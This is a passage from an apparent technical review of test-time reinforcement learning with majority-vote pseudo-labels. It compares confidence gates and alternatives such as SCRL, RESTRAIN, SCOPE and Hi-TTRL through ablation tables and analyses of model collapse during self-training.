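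| Minerva | 10.1 | 14.5 | 41.6 | +27.1 |
| GPQA | 23.0 | 25.5 | 25.4 | −0.1 |
| Average | 23.6 | 41.6 | 49.3 | +7.7 |

Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, accounts for 5.4 points of the 7.7-point average gain. Without it, the average gain is 2.8 points, nearly all from AIME 2025. TTRL became unstable on Minerva, and its score of 14.5% is the highest it reached before deteriorating. Preventing such a collapse is valuable, but three of the five benchmarks barely changed, so the average makes the improvement look broader than it was.

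AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, and Yan and colleagues sample 16 answers to each. A problem that the model learns to solve every time therefore adds 3.3 points to the score. The gain of 10.1 points is equivalent to three such problems, and the improvement from 2.6% to 8.4% for the smaller Qwen2.5-3B to fewer than two.

SCRL's score with the 7B model on AIME 2025 fell from 26.9% to 22.8% when the number of rollouts doubled, although more votes should make the labels at least as reliable. Differences of several points on this benchmark may therefore be due to chance.

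Yan and colleagues ran a more convincing test by training Qwen2.5-3B on AIME 2025 alone and testing it on other questions. Its score on MATH-500 rose from 50.0% before training to 65.1% with SCRL and 58.5% with TTRL. On AMC, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 answers was right fell from 67.5% to 54.2% with TTRL but only to 60.2% with SCRL, so SCRL preserved more of the model's variety.

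To find out which parts mattered, they removed components one at a time from the training of Qwen2.5-3B. Together with TTRL, two of those runs form a rough two-by-two comparison:

| Gate on the positive label | Penalties | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 8.4 | 41.5 |
| no | yes | 3.9 | 41.8 |
| yes | no | 1.2 | 37.7 |
| no (TTRL) | no | 2.6 | 39.4 |

With penalties, the gate raises the AIME 2025 score by 4.5 points and lowers the AMC score by 0.3. Yan and colleagues conclude that strict thresholds help on hard questions and can be too restrictive on easier ones. But without penalties, the gated model scores below ungated TTRL on both benchmarks, and on AIME 2025 it scores slightly below the untrained model's 1.9%. Adding penalties to the gated model raises its scores by 7.2 points on AIME 2025 and 3.8 on AMC, more than the gate adds on either benchmark.

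The comparison is imperfect because TTRL also lacks SCRL's graded reward and entropy term. If the entropy term was still active in the run without penalties, every rejected question would have pushed the model towards its most confident answers, which could explain some of the damage. The differences are also small, since 2.6% and 1.2% on AIME 2025 are about 12 and 6 correct answers out of 480. Even so, these results don't support the idea that adding SCRL's two thresholds to TTRL is enough to improve it.

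Yan and colleagues also varied the thresholds with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this time using 64 rollouts for the vote:

| Minimum vote share | Minimum margin | AIME 2025 (%) | AMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 19.0 | 66.6 |
| 0.375 | 0 | 18.8 | 66.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.0625 | 18.8 | 68.8 |
| 0.375 | 0.125 | 22.8 | 67.5 or 68.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.25 | 22.6 | 65.6 |

The paper reports two AMC scores for the standard setting that differ by one point, which is as large as some of the effects in question. On AMC, a middle margin scores best, and the strictest margin scores about three points lower than 0.0625. On AIME 2025, the scores cluster around 19 and around 22.7, a gap close to the value of one problem. The paper uses the highest minimum vote share in its sweep, so the sweep can't show where a stricter minimum would begin to lower scores.

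Turning off the entropy term lowered the scores to 19.0% and 64.4%. Doubling its coefficient gave 19.0% and 63.7%. The method is about as sensitive to this coefficient as to either threshold, so it is hard to attribute SCRL's lead over TTRL to the gate.

### When the gate leaves too little to learn from

SCRL made its largest gain with the 7B model on Minerva, but with Qwen2.5-3B it scored lower than TTRL on that benchmark, 29.5% to 31.6%. When the number of rollouts doubled, TTRL rose to 33.5% and SCRL stayed at 29.5%.

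Yan and colleagues attribute the loss to a shortage of positive labels. The problems require knowledge of physics that a small model often lacks, so its answers vary and few questions reach the threshold. Formatting makes this worse, because Minerva's answers can differ in numerical precision or take equivalent forms, and the vote may count these as separate answers.

Suppose 15 of 32 rollouts reach the right value but write it in three different ways, with seven, five and three votes, while the most common wrong answer has six. The top vote share is 7/32, or 0.22, and the gate rejects the question. If the program counted the three versions as one answer, its share would be 0.47 and its lead over the wrong answer 0.28, and the question would pass easily. The version with three votes could also get a penalty for being rare. Better answer matching would fix both problems without lowering the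 threshold.

Extra rollouts would not help an answer whose probability is below the threshold, because a larger vote only makes the gate more likely to reject it. This fits SCRL's unchanged score. However, Yan and colleagues do not report how many Minerva questions passed the gate, so their explanation is plausible but unproven.

The same thresholds, applied to the same questions, therefore left one model with too little training signal and kept another from collapsing. A fixed threshold has to suit both the questions and the model, which is hard to check in advance without labelled data.

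### Where other methods find the best threshold

Some methods also exclude questions on which the majority is too strong. Bai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTVS*, have the model rewrite each question in other words and train on the different versions. A question qualifies only if its vote share lies between a lower and an upper limit. They call this share "group accuracy", but they compute it against the majority answer, so it measures agreement. They tested five settings on MATH-500:

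| Lower limit | Upper limit | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 86.4 | 72.0 |
| 0.125 | 0.875 | 90.3 | 75.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 86.2 | 72.4 |
| 0.125 | 0.625 | 88.4 | 73.8 |
| 0.125 | 1 | 88.7 | 73.2 |

Both models do best with the middle value of each limit. A lower limit of 0.25, well below SCRL's minimum of 0.375, is no better than having none. The upper limit would exclude group D, whose wrong answer has 29 of 32 votes. It would also exclude many correct answers, but the models can learn little more from those questions under GRPO. Removing the upper limit lowered the two models' scores by 1.6 and 1.8 points.

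The peak at 0.125 is surprisingly sharp. Qwen3-4B answers 64% of MATH-500 correctly before training, so presumably few questions have a vote share between 0.125 and 0.25, yet excluding them lowers the final score by four points. The rewritten versions may magnify the effect, because excluding a question also excludes its rewrites. The second model shows the same pattern, which is encouraging, but we would need repeated runs to tell how much of the peak is real.

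*RESTRAIN* (2025) instead uses its cut-off to decide which low-consensus questions to penalise. A middle value worked best here too. A cut-off of 2 left in too much noise, and cut-offs of 5 and 8 lowered accuracy by suppressing reasoning with moderate support.

The best evidence that abstention alone can help comes from *GATES* (Stein, Huang and Goldstein, 2026). *GATES* uses one model as both tutor and student. The tutor sees the question and a document that helps with it, while the student sees only the question. The tutor answers eight times, and if at least four answers agree, the student learns to reproduce the tutor's full reasoning from the responses with that answer. Otherwise the question adds nothing to the loss. The loss is averaged over the accepted text only, so rejections do not shrink the training step.

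The student's average over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 20.2% to 35.4% with the gate and to 31.1% without it, so the gate accounts for 4.3 of the 15.2 points gained. On 50 held-out questions of the same kind as the training data, accuracy was 62% with the gate and 54% without it, a difference of four questions.

The experiment's design complicates the result. When Stein and colleagues built the data set, they dropped every question on which fewer than five of eight tutor answers agreed, so even the ungated run used filtered questions. The gate also removes responses that disagree with the majority on accepted questions, and some of the benefit may come from that. With its document, the tutor was right on 70% of the training questions, compared with 36% for the student, so the votes came from a much better-informed source than in TTRL.

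Without such an advantage, a gate may not protect the model. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small model for images and text answered each question seven times and trained on the consensus answer when confidence exceeded 0.5. Repeating this process lowered the model's accuracy. The suggested explanation is that the model produced nearly identical reasoning each time, so its labels increasingly reflected its own biases.

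A middle threshold also worked best in AllSpark's *Verify Before You Distill* (2026), which uses distillation, where a student model writes the responses and a stronger teacher model supplies a signal for every token. The teacher first attempts the question five times, and a program compares each attempt with the known correct answer. The threshold applies to the number of correct attempts, so unlike a gate based on votes, this one rejects a teacher that gives the same wrong answer all five times.

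The sweep used mathematics questions and a student model with four billion parameters. Requiring three correct attempts out of five gave the best score on all three benchmarks. On HMMT, a university-run competition for high-school students, the score was 58.0% with this threshold, 54.3% without a gate, and 52.0% when all five attempts had to be correct. Too strict a threshold can therefore be worse than none, even when the gate measures correctness directly. This result is only weak evidence for where to set a vote-share threshold, because 60% of attempts can agree on a wrong answer.

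In that sweep, the student still learned from rejected questions through GRPO with the true answers. AllSpark separately tested skipping these questions entirely, using a gate that required two correct attempts out of three. Averaged over the three mathematics benchmarks, the four-billion-parameter student scored 62.2% without a gate, 63.5% when it skipped the rejected questions and 64.7% when it learned from them with GRPO. A 35-billion-parameter student scored 71.6%, 71.7% and 72.3% under the same conditions. On the rejected questions, the students' own groups of four responses contained both right and wrong answers 79% of the time for the smaller model and 85% for the larger one. Most of the rejected questions could therefore still have taught the student something, given a reliable way to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

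## Training experiments that grade or redirect the signal instead of discarding it

A gate discards questions that fall just below its threshold, but these are often the hard questions, from which the model has the most to learn. The model's rollouts already agree on easy questions, so GRPO gets little signal from them. On hard questions, the model often reaches the right answer, but not often enough for it to win the vote. *RESTRAIN* reports that, on a set of competition problems, the share of questions with at least one right answer among 64 rollouts is far higher than the share where the majority answer is right.

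The same paper tests fairly directly what happens when such questions are discarded. Qwen3-4B-Base was trained on 14,000 competition problems and, separately, on 5,000 synthetic ones. One run kept only questions with a high vote share, a filter that Shafayat and colleagues proposed in 2025. The scores are averages over six benchmarks outside the training data.

| Training | Competition problems (%) | Synthetic problems (%) |
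|---|---|---|
| none | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| TTRL | 42.2 | 41.8 |
| only questions with a high vote share | 42.8 | 41.6 |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0 | 49.5 |
| GRPO with reference answers | 51.4 | 53.0 |

The filter gained 0.6 points on one data set and lost 0.2 on the other, while training with reference answers gained nine to eleven points over TTRL. Discarding weak majorities therefore recovered almost none of the gain available from better labels. The rejected questions may not explain the whole gap, because some accepted questions also had wrong labels.

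Weak majorities are wrong more often than strong ones in most settings, so a method that keeps them has to give them less weight or find a better label. SoftMatch gradually reduced the weight of less confident labels for images. For language models, ScPO weighted its preference pairs and SCRL graded its rewards for the same purpose.

### Trusting weak majorities less

RESTRAIN uses every answer to a question as a pseudo-label, each with its own weight. If answer j has vote share fⱼ, then

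wⱼ = g(fⱼ) / Σ g(fₗ)
loss = u · Σ wⱼ · (GRPO loss with answer j as the label)

where g is a bell curve with an adjustable centre and width. A right answer with few votes now earns some reward, while TTRL would only penalise it.

If the most frequent answer has fewer than κ votes, RESTRAIN sets all rewards to zero and gives every rollout the same negative advantage, −δ. This trains the model to be less likely to produce any of those rollouts, including those with correct answers.

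The factor u is g applied to the untrained model's vote share. It stays fixed, and *RESTRAIN* reports that this worked better than recalculating the weights during training. Sharpening may explain why, since it raises vote shares whether or not the answers improve.

RESTRAIN's 8.8-point lead over TTRL on the competition problems reflects the combined effect of all three changes, and it depends partly on one benchmark, MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. RESTRAIN scored 80.9% there, against 59.4% for TTRL and 73.7% for training with the true answers. A model's own votes can hardly be better labels than the answer key, so something else, perhaps better formatting, probably helped. Without that benchmark, RESTRAIN leads TTRL by 6.2 points and trails training with the true answers by 2.0. For OctoThinker-8B, a model derived from Llama, the six-benchmark averages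 were 30.6% with TTRL, 35.8% with RESTRAIN and 39.6% with the true answers.

Wang and colleagues, who split majority errors into sampling errors and systematic ones, use the vote share to adjust training on preference pairs. Their method is called PC-Dr.DPO, short for prompt-conditional distributionally robust direct preference optimization. It forms eight pairs per question, each with one response that gives the chosen answer and one that doesn't. For each pair, ν measures how strongly the model already prefers the first response, compared with the model that wrote the rollouts. The weight of pair i is

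νᵢ^(1/β) / Σ νₖ^(1/β), with β = 2 · vote share

A weak majority gives a small β, which concentrates the weight on pairs the model already orders the same way as the label. Those pairs change the model less because each pair's contribution is proportional to 1 − ν.

The adjustment is mild. Suppose a question has two pairs, with ν = 0.6 and ν = 0.4. At a vote share of 0.25, they get weights of 69% and 31%, and at 0.91 they get 56% and 44%. If the pairs would otherwise affect the update equally, the update is about 6% smaller at the lower share. At the first gradient step after new rollouts, every ν is 0.5, so the vote share has no effect.

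Even so, varying β seemed to matter in a test that changed nothing else. With Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, replacing the variable β with a constant lowered the score from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC and from 73.3% to 72.3% on MATH-500. TTRL scored 44.8% and 70.9%, respectively. This is one of the few experiments that isolate the use of vote share, but AMC has only 83 problems, so the larger difference amounts to about three of them. Because the adjustment is so small, we would want repeated runs before relying on this result.

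Across five models and six benchmarks, PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three label-free baselines, none of them a hard gate, in 24 of 30 settings. It was ahead in 18 of these, tied in four, and collapsed along with every baseline in the other two, both on AIME 2025.

Some of PC-Dr.DPO's largest leads came where TTRL made the model worse. On mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct fell from 39.5% to 10.9% with TTRL but rose to 45.3% with PC-Dr.DPO. Wang and colleagues report the last checkpoint of each run, so the scores include any decline late in training.

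Two other parts of PC-Dr.DPO may explain some of this stability. First, it chooses the answer whose rollouts gained the most total log-probability from the previous update, rather than the most frequent answer. Going back to plain votes lowered scores by 1.2 points on AMC and 1.9 on MATH-500. Second, it stores a question's rollouts once they all agree. If a later vote picks a different answer, the model trains on the stored rollouts instead. Removing this cache lowered Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's score on MATH-500 from 58.4% to 56.3%. However, because the cache keeps any answer the rollouts once agreed on, it could also stop a model from correcting a unanimous mistake.

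SCOPE, which *Beyond Majority Voting* presented at ACL in July 2026, counts confident rollouts for more in the vote. It averages token confidence within each reasoning step, then averages over the steps, and adds up the results for each answer:

score of answer y = Σ (average step confidence of each rollout that gives y)

SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups, each with its own label. To choose a subgroup's label, it draws votes at random with replacement from the whole pool and takes a weighted vote among them. If the original vote was close, different subgroups can get different labels, so both leading answers earn some reward. The subgroup size varies during training to balance agreement with the labels against their variety.

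The ablation separates the two ideas:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 16.5 | 9.9 | 47.1 | 27.4 |
| confidence weights only | 16.7 | 11.1 | 47.9 | 26.9 |
| subgroups only | 20.4 | 11.8 | 47.7 | 28.4 |
| both | 22.5 | 14.9 | 52.7 | 31.0 |

In SCOPE's training runs with the 1.5B model, confidence weights alone raised label accuracy from 25.4% to 29.6% with a single label per question, but barely changed test scores. This small benefit agrees with Althoubi's measurements on fixed models, where weighting rarely changed the winning answer. Adding subgroups brought label accuracy to 30.7%. Across four mathematics benchmarks, the full method beat TTRL by 1.8 to 4.4 points, depending on the model, and used about 10% more computation.

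### Sending weak majorities to a verifier

Lower trust limits the damage from a wrong label but doesn't replace it. TTRL-CoCoV, the method in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, tries to find a better label by having the model check its own answers. It takes 64 votes and sorts the questions by vote share:

- Below 0.4, the model checks each of the five most frequent answers eight times by substituting it back into the problem. An answer passes if more than half of the checks approve it. The passing answer with the most votes becomes the label, and if none passes, training skips the question.
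- From 0.4 to just under 0.6, the majority answer is the label, without any checks.
- From 0.6 upwards, the majority answer is again the label, and it also serves as the answer key for training the model as a verifier. Matching rollouts get a bonus if they are unusually long or short, which is meant to keep the reasoning varied.

The zones reflect how much checking improved on the majority label. The improvement peaked at just over five percentage points when the vote share was low and was close to zero otherwise. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* reports no runs with thresholds other than 0.4 and 0.6, so we don't know how sensitive the method is to these values.

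Its baselines do include SCRL, which has a hard gate. The models trained on the same 14,000 competition problems as in RESTRAIN. Pass@1 is the average accuracy of single answers, and pass@16 is the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right. Both are averaged over six test sets.

| | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 (%) | Pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| untrained | 31.3 | 63.3 | 31.1 | 66.1 |
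| TTRL | 32.7 | 51.3 | 38.2 | 59.5 |
| SCRL | 35.7 | 57.1 | 38.3 | 60.6 |
| TTRL-CoCoV | 42.5 | 70.0 | 44.4 | 72.5 |
| GRPO with true answers | 45.6 | 70.2 | 50.6 | 74.2 |

TTRL made single answers more accurate but reduced the number of questions the models could solve in 16 attempts. SCRL roughly halved that drop on the 4B model. On the 8B model, it reduced the drop only slightly, and its single-answer accuracy was about the same as TTRL's. TTRL-CoCoV avoided the drop.

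The verifier appears to account for little of the improvement. Over the five benchmarks in the ablation, the 4B model's average pass@1 was 32.9% with TTRL and 35.8% with an objective that credits the model when at least one of several answers matches the label. Adding the verifier raised the average to 37.0%, and then adding the length bonus raised it to 42.3%. The verifier helped on both AIME sets but slightly lowered the scores on AMC and GPQA. No run used the length bonus without the verifier, so their effects may depend on each other.

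Training the verifier mattered in the full method. When the verifier stayed frozen at its initial ability, the 4B model's score on AIME 2025 fell from 18.2% to 9.8%. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap* acknowledges that this is a problem for weak models, because they have few strong majorities to train a verifier on and need a good verifier for the questions without one.

### Changing the votes before training

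*Hi-TTRL* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) intervenes while the model is still producing rollouts. The model first writes 16 rollouts. If their vote share lies between 0.25 and 0.75, training uses them as they are. Otherwise the model writes 16 more that begin with a hint, the opening of a solution the model itself generated. The final vote and the GRPO advantages then use all 32.

Hints come from a modified version of the model's own distribution, in which an opening h has a probability proportional to

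(probability of h under the model)^α

After a weak majority, α is 4, which favours the model's most likely openings. All 16 new rollouts share one opening of up to 512 tokens and tend to converge. After a strong majority, α is 0.25, which evens out the differences between openings. The new rollouts start from four different openings of up to 256 tokens each, so they tend to diverge.

Computing this distribution exactly would require every possible opening, so the sampler approximates it. It repeatedly rewrites the end of a draft opening and accepts the new version with probability

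min(1, (new probability / old probability)^(α − 1))

With α = 4, the sampler always accepts a version that is twice as likely as the old one, but accepts one that is half as likely only 12.5% of the time. With α = 0.25, it always accepts the less likely version and accepts the more likely one 59% of the time.

Rollouts given the same hint can agree because they share a beginning, so a higher vote share after hinting is weaker evidence than the same share among independent rollouts. Xu and colleagues tested whether hints did more than increase agreement, using Qwen3-1.7B on Minerva. They found that they did, since after hints on weak majorities, the leading answer often changed and the rollouts' average accuracy rose.

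Across five mathematics benchmarks, Hi-TTRL scored 7.4 points higher than TTRL with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 2.7 higher with Qwen3-1.7B and 1.5 higher with Qwen3-4B. TTRL collapsed on Minerva with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the lead for that model falls to 4.5 points without that benchmark. Xu and colleagues repeated each evaluation ten times, which reduces noise in testing but not the variation between training runs.

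They also tested the two kinds of hint separately on AMC:

| | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 44.9 | 48.2 |
| hints after weak majorities only | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| hints after strong majorities only | 45.1 | 53.7 |
| both | 48.1 | 54.5 |

For the 4B model, almost all of the gain came from questions with strong majorities, which a minimum vote share would not discard. This supports the calculation that GRPO learns little from nearly unanimous questions. For the smaller model, neither kind of hint helped much without the other.

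Part of the gain comes from the extra rollouts. When TTRL used twice as many rollouts for both voting and training, the 1.5B model scored 46.9%, about 60% of the way from ordinary TTRL to Hi-TTRL. With Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the rollouts didn't improve average accuracy, but Hi-TTRL still gained 3.4 points.

Changing only the sampling temperature (low for weak majorities, high for strong ones) reduced Qwen3-1.7B's score on Minerva from 30.6% to 23.7%, whereas Hi-TTRL raised it to 32.7%. On AIME 2024, Hi-TTRL used 54% more GPU time than TTRL.

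### Measuring agreement in the reasoning

All the methods so far start from votes for final answers. Mehrish and Vascon (2026), in *CoRE*, also measure how similar the reasoning is. They connect every two rollouts that have the same answer, with a strength of

(0.1 + 0.9 · similarity) · √(wᵢwⱼ)

The similarity, from 0 to 1, measures how much text the two solutions share. Each w is a confidence weight, exp((c − highest c)/0.25), where c is the rollout's average log-probability per token.

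Every rollout starts with an equal share of influence. At each step, its share grows or shrinks depending on how strongly it is connected to influential rollouts. Eventually a group of rollouts with the same answer holds nearly all the influence, and that answer becomes the label. Each rollout's reward then depends on how closely it is connected to that group.

CoRE's gate multiplies each question's loss by the average connection strength within the winning group, computed without the confidence weights. Mehrish and Vascon apply it to the loss because GRPO would cancel any rescaling of the rewards. The multiplier depends little on the number of votes. If all connections in a winning group of n rollouts have strength a, it is a(1 − 1/n), which is 0.88a for eight rollouts and 0.97a for 29. A small group with similar reasoning can therefore get a larger multiplier than a large group whose members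 reason differently.

A minority can also win. Suppose the right answer has n votes and a wrong one has m. Mehrish and Vascon show that the right answer wins approximately when

(similarity factor of the right group) / (similarity factor of the wrong group) > (m − 1)/(n − 1) · e^(−δ/0.25)

where the similarity factor is the first bracket in the connection strength and δ is the right group's lead in average log-probability per token. With eight right votes against 24 wrong ones and equal confidence, the right group would need a factor 3.3 times as high. That is impossible, because the text measure cannot fall below 0.5, which confines the factor to between 0.55 and 1. A difference in confidence has to do most of the work whenever the lead is large.

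On 128 problems with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, CoRE corrected ten wrong majority labels and replaced four right ones with wrong ones. In most of the corrected cases, the majority label came from a cluster of empty or endlessly repetitive responses. One such cluster received five votes, while the right answer, 83, received two. Confidence-weighted voting also corrected these cases, and discarding responses without a valid answer would presumably prevent many of these errors. CoRE succeeded on only one problem where majority voting, weighted voting and the graph without confidence all failed.

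Mehrish and Vascon trained seven models on six question sets, running each of the 42 combinations three times. CoRE improved on the untrained models by an average of 21.7 points, compared with 20.4 for TTRL. Combining confidence weighting with the graph worked better than using either alone, since a confidence-weighted vote without the graph gained about 20.5 points and the graph without confidence gained about 19.4.

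About 70% of CoRE's 1.3-point advantage over TTRL comes from two sets that contain only the level 4 and level 5 problems of MATH-500, where CoRE led by 3.2 and 2.3 points. On the complete MATH-500, which includes the same problems, the average difference was zero. CoRE may help more when all the training questions are hard. These experiments don't isolate the gate's effect, because no run removed only the multiplier.

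### What the methods do with groups A to D

The table compares the mechanisms on the four groups from the earlier example. For RESTRAIN, it uses weights proportional to the votes instead of RESTRAIN's bell curve and counts each scattered vote as a different answer. For SCOPE, confidence is assumed to be equal and 32 votes are redrawn. For Hi-TTRL, the first 16 rollouts are assumed to have the same vote shares as the full group.

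| Method | What the row gives | A: 14 right, 6 wrong | B: 12 right, 9 wrong | C: 8 wrong, 3 right | D: 29 wrong, 1 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | advantage of each right rollout | +1.13 | +1.29 | −0.58 | −3.11 |
| RESTRAIN | advantage of each right rollout | +0.34 | +0.25 | +0.03 | −2.66 |
| PC-Dr.DPO | β | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.81 |
| SCOPE | chance that a subgroup's label is the runner-up | 3% | 26% | 6% | 0% |
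| TTRL-CoCoV | source of the label | majority | verifier | verifier | majority |
| Hi-TTRL | extra rollouts | none | none | none | 16 |
| CoRE | (m − 1)/(n − 1) for leader against runner-up | 2.6 | 1.4 | 3.5 | 28 |

SCRL's gate discards the correct label in group B, while the other methods can keep it. SCOPE would assign it to about three quarters of the subgroups. CoRE could overturn the correct label if the nine wrong rollouts were more alike or had an average log-probability just 0.08 higher per token.

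In group C, RESTRAIN removes the penalty on the right answer but still favours the wrong one. TTRL-CoCoV could replace the label if the verifier rejects the leading answer and approves the answer with three votes. CoRE could also replace it if the right rollouts led by more than 0.31 in average log-probability. Hi-TTRL leaves the group alone because the group's vote share is exactly at the lower limit.

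None of the methods is likely to correct group D, and several treat it as especially reliable. PC-Dr.DPO applies the least caution to it. TTRL-CoCoV would train the verifier to approve the wrong answer and reject the right one. CoRE cannot choose the right answer because a single rollout has no connections.

Hi-TTRL at least looks for alternative answers, but this can reinforce a wrong answer more strongly if that answer still wins the vote. Suppose the extra rollouts reduce the wrong answer's vote share from 0.91 to 0.75. The penalty on each correct rollout shrinks from −3.11 to −1.73, but the total push towards the wrong answer rises from 0.29 to 0.43 per group member.

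## Observed training runs: what happens to a gate as the model grows more confident

The sharpening theorem predicts that majority-vote training raises the majority answer's vote share whether or not that answer is correct. Logged training runs show how fast the share rises and how differently accuracy can behave as it does.

### How soon questions cross the threshold

The clearest evidence comes from the four MATH-500 problems on which He and colleagues tested their theorem. These runs had no gate, but the table shows how many of the problems would have met a minimum vote share of 0.375.

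| Training step | Vote share of the majority answer | Problems at or above 0.375 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7–15% | 0 of 4 |
| 10 | 18–40% | 2 of 4 |
| 15 | 26–51% | 3 of 4 |
| 20 | 80–91% | 4 of 4 |
| 50 | 98.5–99.8% | 4 of 4 |

The majority answers never changed, so at step 20 the threshold would have accepted exactly the labels it rejected at step 1.

Before designing Hi-TTRL, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC problems with ordinary TTRL, using 32 rollouts for each vote and 16 of them for the update. They tracked the whole question set, sorting questions by the vote share among those 16 into low (below 0.25), middle, and high (0.75 or more). They used the true answers only to monitor the run.

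Low vote shares were common at first and became rarer, while high ones gradually became the most common. Groups with low shares had the least accurate rollouts and the largest positive advantages. Groups with high shares had accurate rollouts but only small positive advantages. This difference follows from the GRPO formula. In a low-share group, at most three of 16 rollouts match the label, so each matching rollout gets an advantage of at least 2.08. In a high-share group, at least 12 match, and each of those gets at most 0.58.

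Xu and colleagues also tracked the fraction of rollouts that got a positive advantage for a wrong answer, which was higher in the low group and close to zero in the high group. This measure understates how often labels were wrong in the low group, because a wrong label there can reward at most 19% of the rollouts. In the high group, a wrong label would reward at least 75% of them, so a rate near zero means that confidently wrong majorities like group D's were rare. On AMC, a fixed threshold of 0.75 would therefore have let through more and more questions, nearly all with correct labels.

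When the same model trained on Minerva, questions again moved from low to high vote shares and the average pseudo-reward rose almost to 1, but the average reward under the true answers fell almost to zero. The run by Wang and colleagues on AIME 2025, where nearly all labels were wrong from the start, also ended with a test accuracy of zero. A gate depends only on the votes, which became more unanimous on both AMC and Minerva.

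### Long runs on many questions

He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 competition problems, once with rewards based on majority votes and once with rewards based on the true answers. For a while, the votes worked at least as well as the true answers on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Then reward accuracy and test scores fell while the average pseudo-reward kept rising. A rollout gets a pseudo-reward of 1 exactly when it matches the majority, so this average equals the average vote share, and vote share is the quantity a gate compares with its threshold.

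Tuning postponed the decline. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, the number of questions per update, the number of rollouts and the penalty for moving away from the original model. Performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting, and the penalty delayed this by only about 40 steps. With the most stable combination, training collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

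The model collapsed sooner with more rollouts per question, even though more rollouts reduce sampling error. It collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts and within 220 with 16, but lasted the whole pass with eight or fewer. He and colleagues suggest that a larger vote strengthens the majority's signal. Unanimous groups probably explain part of the effect, because the model learns nothing from a unanimous group under GRPO. If an answer has a probability of 90%, a group of eight rollouts is unanimous for it 43% of the time, but a group of 32 only 3% of the time. The average push towards the answer is about 0.21 per group member with eight rollouts and 0.28 with 32, so larger groups keep training the model on questions it has nearly settled. Adding rollouts to make a gate more selective may therefore also make the model collapse sooner.

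The speed of sharpening also depends on the model. Among the Qwen models, the average vote share stayed between 0.3 and 0.6 for a mathematics model and a distilled reasoning model, so a threshold of 0.375 would have continued to accept some questions and reject others. For the general base and instruction-tuned models, the average reached 1.0 by step 180, at which point no threshold could have rejected any questions.

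He et al. define collapse as the step at which reward accuracy drops below 1%. A correct label makes every reward on its question correct, so by then the labels must be wrong on more than 99% of the questions. Because agreement is also nearly complete, almost every question looks like group D. Under settings chosen to speed up collapse, seven models reached this point after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from training with true answers. The paper describes the measure as needing no true answers, but reward accuracy is calculated by comparison with them, so anyone training without true answers can't use it as a warning.

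In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 MATH-500 problems, rewarding each rollout by its average log-probability per token instead of by a vote. The model's greedy answer, which it gives by always picking the most probable next token, changed in correctness on only three problems, twice from wrong to right and once from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its existing answer. In the two successes, the most confident of the eight rollouts was usually right even though the greedy answer was wrong.

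### Wrong labels that did little visible harm

Some of He and colleagues' other runs suggest that wrong labels did not cause all of this damage. This weakens the case for a gate that removes most wrong labels but also loses a good deal of signal.

One experiment used 32 problems on which the untrained model's majority answer had more than 40% of 64 votes and was almost always wrong. A minimum vote share of 0.375 would have accepted all of these answers as labels. Training used votes among eight rollouts, and one or two labels were right in a few early steps, but none were right after step 100. The model's scores on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose.

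He and colleagues argue that sharpening carries over to unseen problems and helps wherever the model's preference is right. But the labels may have had little to do with the gain. He and colleagues also cite work that attributes early gains from such rewards to learning the output format, and other researchers have found that even random rewards improve some base models. A run with random rewards on the same 32 problems would help test whether the labels mattered.

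Whether the model collapsed also depended on the size of the training set. He and colleagues trained on random subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems, always for 600 steps of 32 questions. The model remained stable with 128 problems or fewer and collapsed with 512 or more. When they repeated the runs on 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds, the model never collapsed on 32 problems and always collapsed on 512. On the 32 problems, the votes became nearly unanimous, but accuracy stayed high.

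Small training sets are not always safe. Wang and colleagues saw accuracy fall to zero on AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The results are compatible if their test questions were also the training questions, as is usual for TTRL, because accuracy on those questions then depends on whether the labels are correct. A small set seems to protect the model's performance on other questions but not on the ones in the set.

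Over 600 steps, the model saw each question 600 times in the smallest set, about 38 times in the set of 512, and barely more than once in the largest. It collapsed on the sets whose questions it had seen least often, so repeated sharpening of single questions cannot explain the effect of set size.

### How questions pull each other towards one answer

Peize Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers an explanation based on parameters that questions share. Some of them move all answers in the same direction, for example towards a favourite number or a certain format. In Ding's model, each of N questions has two possible answers, + and −, and the log-odds of + on question i are

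zᵢ = uᵢ + λv

where uᵢ belongs to that question alone, v is shared by all, and λ sets how strongly v acts. With three rollouts per vote, and p as the probability of +, one update on a question moves its log-odds on average in proportion to

F(z) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is positive when + is the favourite and negative when − is, so every question drifts towards its favourite. Over a whole training run,

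average change in zᵢ per step ∝ F(zᵢ)/N + λ² · (mean of F over all questions)

The first term is the question's own sharpening, which slows as N grows because each question comes up less often. The second is the shared push that every question contributes to, which doesn't shrink with N.

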